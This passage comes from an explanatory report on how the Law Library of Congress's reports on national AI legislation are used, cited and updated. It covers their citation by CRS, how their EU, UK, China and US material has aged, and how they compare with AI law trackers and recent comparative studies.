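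## Who uses the reports, and how far can they be relied on today?

Librarians have publicized the reports and readers open them, but public citations are scarce, and there is little public evidence of how Congress has used them. The reports are good evidence of what the law was when they were written, but weak evidence of what it is now, particularly in places that have legislated since.

### Notices, catalogs and page views

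Most of the visible evidence that the reports are used is publicity. Price and Slaw announced the 2019 survey to librarians and Canadian lawyers, and beSpacific reproduced the Law Library's blog post about it word for word. For the 2023 list, Information Today's *Law Library of Congress Publishes Report on Global AI Legislation* passed on Cantekin's post to readers of the library trade press. These notices show that people who work with legal information thought the reports worth sharing. But they largely repeat the Law Library's own description, so they are not independent reviews, and they don't show that anyone read beyond that description.

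Library catalogs are even weaker evidence of use. Texas A&M University's catalog lists the survey by Gesley and colleagues as a government document and links to it through the Federal Depository Library Program, which distributes federal publications to libraries. Students there can find the survey, but the entry doesn't show whether any have. A resource list is slightly better evidence, because someone chose its contents. We Count, an AI project at the Inclusive Design Research Centre, includes the survey in its online collection, with a one-sentence summary that adds almost nothing to the title.

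The best evidence of readership is the Law Library of Congress's list of its most viewed reports from 2025. The 2025 conflict report came third, behind reports on corporate criminal liability and the regulation of IVF, and was the only AI report in the top ten. The list has no view counts, so third place could mean a few hundred views or many thousands. It also leaves out reports published before 2025, including the other three AI reports, and doesn't separate congressional staff from students or the general public. The email announcing the conflict report went out only in December. If the report went online at about the same time, third place is more impressive because it had little time to attract readers.

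### What the citations take from the reports

A citation is stronger evidence than a page view, because it can show what someone used a report for. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an issue of the Association of Research Libraries' journal, cites the 2019 survey in endnote 11, without a page number. The neighboring notes cite the US government's plan for AI research, a United Nations University paper on geopolitics and a news story about an international research alliance.

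The endnote probably belongs to an article by Geneva Henry, then dean of libraries at George Washington University. Her article opens with an assessment of national investments in AI, according to infoDOCKET's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Is the Focus of the Latest* (2019), and the notes in the Association of Research Libraries journal fit that subject. If the endnote is hers, she most likely used the survey as background on what governments were doing, not as authority on any one country's law.

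As of 2026, a large, volunteer-written online encyclopedia also still cited the survey in its article on AI regulation. The editors use it to support one general point, that AI regulation is an emerging issue in jurisdictions such as the EU, and cite newer sources for the details of EU law.

Two citations are far too few to measure the reports' influence on scholarship. A search of a large citation index could well find more, but it would still miss lawyers, officials and students who sensibly use a report's footnotes to find a foreign statute and then cite only the statute.

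### Use in Congress

The June 2025 report on AI regulation from the Congressional Research Service offers a fair test, because it covers three jurisdictions that the Law Library has also studied. It has 170 notes, and none of them cites a Law Library report. The analysts combined official documents with work by other organizations:

| Jurisdiction | Official documents | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
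| United Kingdom | The 2023 policy paper on AI regulation, the 2025 action plan, a bill in the House of Lords | The House of Commons Library, Deloitte, the law firm DAC Beachcroft |
| EU | The European Commission's 2021 proposal, the text of the AI Act | The European Parliament's research service, the law firm Simmons & Simmons, think tanks |
| China | A Stanford translation of the 2017 national plan | The law firms Reed Smith, White & Case and DLA Piper, academic articles, a Georgetown University research center |

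The dates may explain much of this. In June 2025 the Law Library's newest published chapters on AI in the EU and the United Kingdom were almost two years old, and the EU chapter described a bill that had since become law. Its only published chapter on AI in China was from January 2019, four years before the Chinese government issued its rules on generative AI. The 2025 conflict report has chapters on all three, but it is dated two months after the CRS report. So an analyst who knew the Law Library's work well could have had good reason not to cite it.

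An earlier CRS overview, *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris 2023), shows a similar pattern. Its discussion of the EU's bill cites the Commission, the World Economic Forum, the Brookings Institution and an academic article. The overview is dated August 4, 2023, only four days after the Law Library emailed subscribers about its safety report. The 2019 survey was available, but it predates the bill by more than two years.

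Two reports are also a small part of what the Congressional Research Service publishes on artificial intelligence. Its product list, *Artificial Intelligence*, includes other reports, legal briefings, videos and a podcast.

Footnotes in Congressional Research Service (CRS) reports are poor evidence of how much Congress uses the Law Library's work. Members and committees can put questions directly to the Law Library, which often answers them privately, and staff who receive such an answer have no need to cite a published report. The Law Library says its specialists also give expert testimony to Congress. A hearing transcript or committee report that drew on their AI research would be much better evidence of congressional use than more CRS footnotes.

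The Law Library normally writes these reports in response to a request, so at least one government office probably wanted each one. That doesn't show that any report changed a bill or a vote.

### How the EU material has aged

Correct statements about the EU's AI rules can quickly become misleading. The table shows how two Law Library reports and the later CRS report described those rules.

| Source | What a reader learns | What happened afterwards |
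|---|---|---|
| 2019 survey | An expert group had drafted ethics guidelines and planned a final version for March 2019 | The Commission published the final guidelines in April 2019 and proposed a binding AI Act in April 2021 |
| 2023 safety report | The EU intended to adopt the AI Act by the end of 2023 | The EU signed the Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024 |
| CRS report, June 2025 | Duties for all high-risk AI systems would apply from August 2026 | An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 |

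The National Law Review reported the postponement in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, less than a week before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. The later of the new dates applies to high-risk AI in products. The 2025 conflict report has an EU chapter, but it came out almost a year before the amendment, so none of the Law Library's four reports has the current dates.

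Readers could make larger errors by relying on older sources. Someone who relied on the 2019 survey would think that the EU had only voluntary guidelines and would not know about the AI Act. Someone who relied on the 2023 safety report would know roughly what the Act was meant to do but not its final text. A reader of the Congressional Research Service report would know about the Act but have the wrong deadline. Some of the report's dates were wrong even when it came out. It gives August 2025 as the start of most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, but the Act set August 2026. The Act also gave makers of some high-risk products until August 2027.

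A reader can check all this in EUR-Lex, the EU's free official database of its law:

1. **Identify the kind of document.** The 2018 draft guidelines were not a bill, so they have no legislative history to follow. The reader has to find the final guidelines on the Commission's website and then search separately for binding law on the same subject.
2. **Follow a bill to its outcome.** The page for the Commission's proposal of April 21, 2021 links to the legislative procedure, which lists each stage up to adoption. It leads to Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act.
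3. **Look for amendments.** EUR-Lex publishes consolidated versions, which merge a law with later changes. They are for convenience and have no legal force, so the amending law in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, is the final authority.
4. **Find the date on which each duty applies.** An EU law can be in force for years before all its duties apply. In the AI Act, Article 113 sets these dates. The first bans applied from February 2, 2025, six months after the Act entered into force.

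The same method works for other countries with a good official database. It is much harder to use where the government publishes laws late or only in a language the reader doesn't know.

### Other entries have aged differently

Some findings stay accurate longer than those on the EU. In July 2023 the Law Library reported that the United Kingdom had no general AI law. The Congressional Research Service reported the same in June 2025, although the governing party had changed and a member of the House of Lords had introduced a bill. Someone still relying on the 2023 chapter would have been right on the main point, but only because the law happened not to change.

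For China, the 2019 survey is now more useful as a record of the government's intentions than as a guide to current law. It sets out a plan to have an initial legal and ethical system for AI by 2025, which readers can compare with the result. By June 2025, China had rules on deepfakes and generative AI, and rules on labeling AI-generated content were due to take effect that September, but its national legislature was not considering a draft of a general AI law.

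The US entry shows how hard it is to update the reports' figures. James Martin found 39 bills in the 115th Congress that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence". Harris reported 235 search results for the 117th Congress, about six times as many, but CRS staff found that only 75 of those bills focused on AI or machine learning or had provisions on them. Her later search, for the 118th Congress, also included the terms "machine learning" and "facial recognition". It produced 94 bills by June 2023, of which CRS kept 40. Because Martin's figure comes from a search for a single phrase, the raw totals exaggerate the growth, and the screened totals aren't comparable with his figure either. To update it properly, a reader would have to repeat his search for each later Congress.

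### Comparison with trackers and recent research

A better starting point for current law is a tracker, which is a web page or document that an organization revises as laws change. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who work on data protection and AI governance, updated its tracker of AI law and policy in October 2026. Law firms also run trackers. The Congressional Research Service cited the China page of White & Case's tracker, then about two months old, for China's labeling rules.

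Researchers have also begun to compare countries by a common method. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists 13 jurisdictions and compares policy in eight: China, the EU, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its account of policy is current to August 15, 2026. The researchers chose the eight to cover different forms of government and levels of technical capacity, and they warn that the sample can't show how common any approach is worldwide. They score policy separately from resources, so a country doesn't get a higher policy score merely for having more computing power or a larger economy.

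*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers a narrower subject in more places. General-purpose AI means models, such as those behind chatbots, that can do many tasks. Nine of the 20 jurisdictions have no chapter in the Law Library's 2023 or 2025 reports: Chile, Germany, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan. The mapping also covers some jurisdictions within countries, including Dubai and the Australian state of New South Wales.

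| | Law Library reports | IAPP tracker | The two 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Fixed, from January 2019 to August 2025 | Updated October 2026 | August 2026 |
| Depth | From under half a page per country in 2019 to about 18 pages in the 2023 safety report | Brief entries | Depends on the categories that the researchers chose |
| Sourcing | Footnotes, often to official texts | Links to laws and policies | Inventories of laws and policies |
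| Access | Free to read and, in the United States, free to republish | Free to read | Free to read |
| Comparability | Good within the 2023 safety report, weak in the 2019 survey | Moderate, because entries share a format | Strongest, because researchers apply one framework throughout |

The two papers also include more detail about how the researchers chose which countries to cover. Readers need this information to generalize, because a sample that leans toward Europe, as the 2019 survey's does, can make European approaches look typical.

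However, to make countries comparable by scoring them or sorting their laws into categories, researchers have to decide in advance what matters, and they may lose details that don't fit. The Law Library can explain in prose that New Zealand had no rule against driverless tests because its law had never addressed the question. In a table with columns for "permitted" and "prohibited", New Zealand would look like a country that had decided to allow them.

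### What the reports do well

The reports' clearest advantage is that specialists work from laws in the original language. Such expertise is scarce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* chose its countries partly by the languages its team could read, while the Law Library has specialists and contractors for many more countries. Its 2025 conflict report has chapters on Iran, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, and neither 2026 paper includes any of them in its comparison. For such countries, a year-old chapter by someone who knows the legal system may be better than anything newer in English.

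The Congressional Research Service (CRS) report shows what can go wrong without direct access to the law. It dates China's labeling rules to March 2024, but the year is almost certainly a slip, because its two sources for the rules are law firm pages from March 2025, one of which calls the measures new in its title. A specialist reading the official Chinese text would have seen the date. The Law Library's reports contain mistakes too, such as the misdated newspaper article in the India entry, but they give readers the means to catch them.

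Named authors are another advantage, because a reader can look up a specialist's other work on the same country. The cover of the 2019 survey by Gesley and colleagues gives the directorate's phone number and email address, so a reader who finds a contradiction can ask about it.

Because the reports describe the law as of a fixed date, they are unreliable for current law but valuable as history. Trackers usually replace old text with new, so a reader in 2026 can't easily use one to find out what a government was planning in 2018. The 2019 survey records the state of regulation at that time, including unfinished plans such as South Korea's charter on robot ethics. That record would be useful to a historian, or to a court asking what lawmakers knew at the time.

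The survey also has a fixed date, and its cover includes the statement "It has not been updated", so readers know to check anything that could have changed since January 2019. The age of a tracker's entries can be harder to judge, because its most recent update may have covered only some countries and left other entries older than the date at the top of the page.
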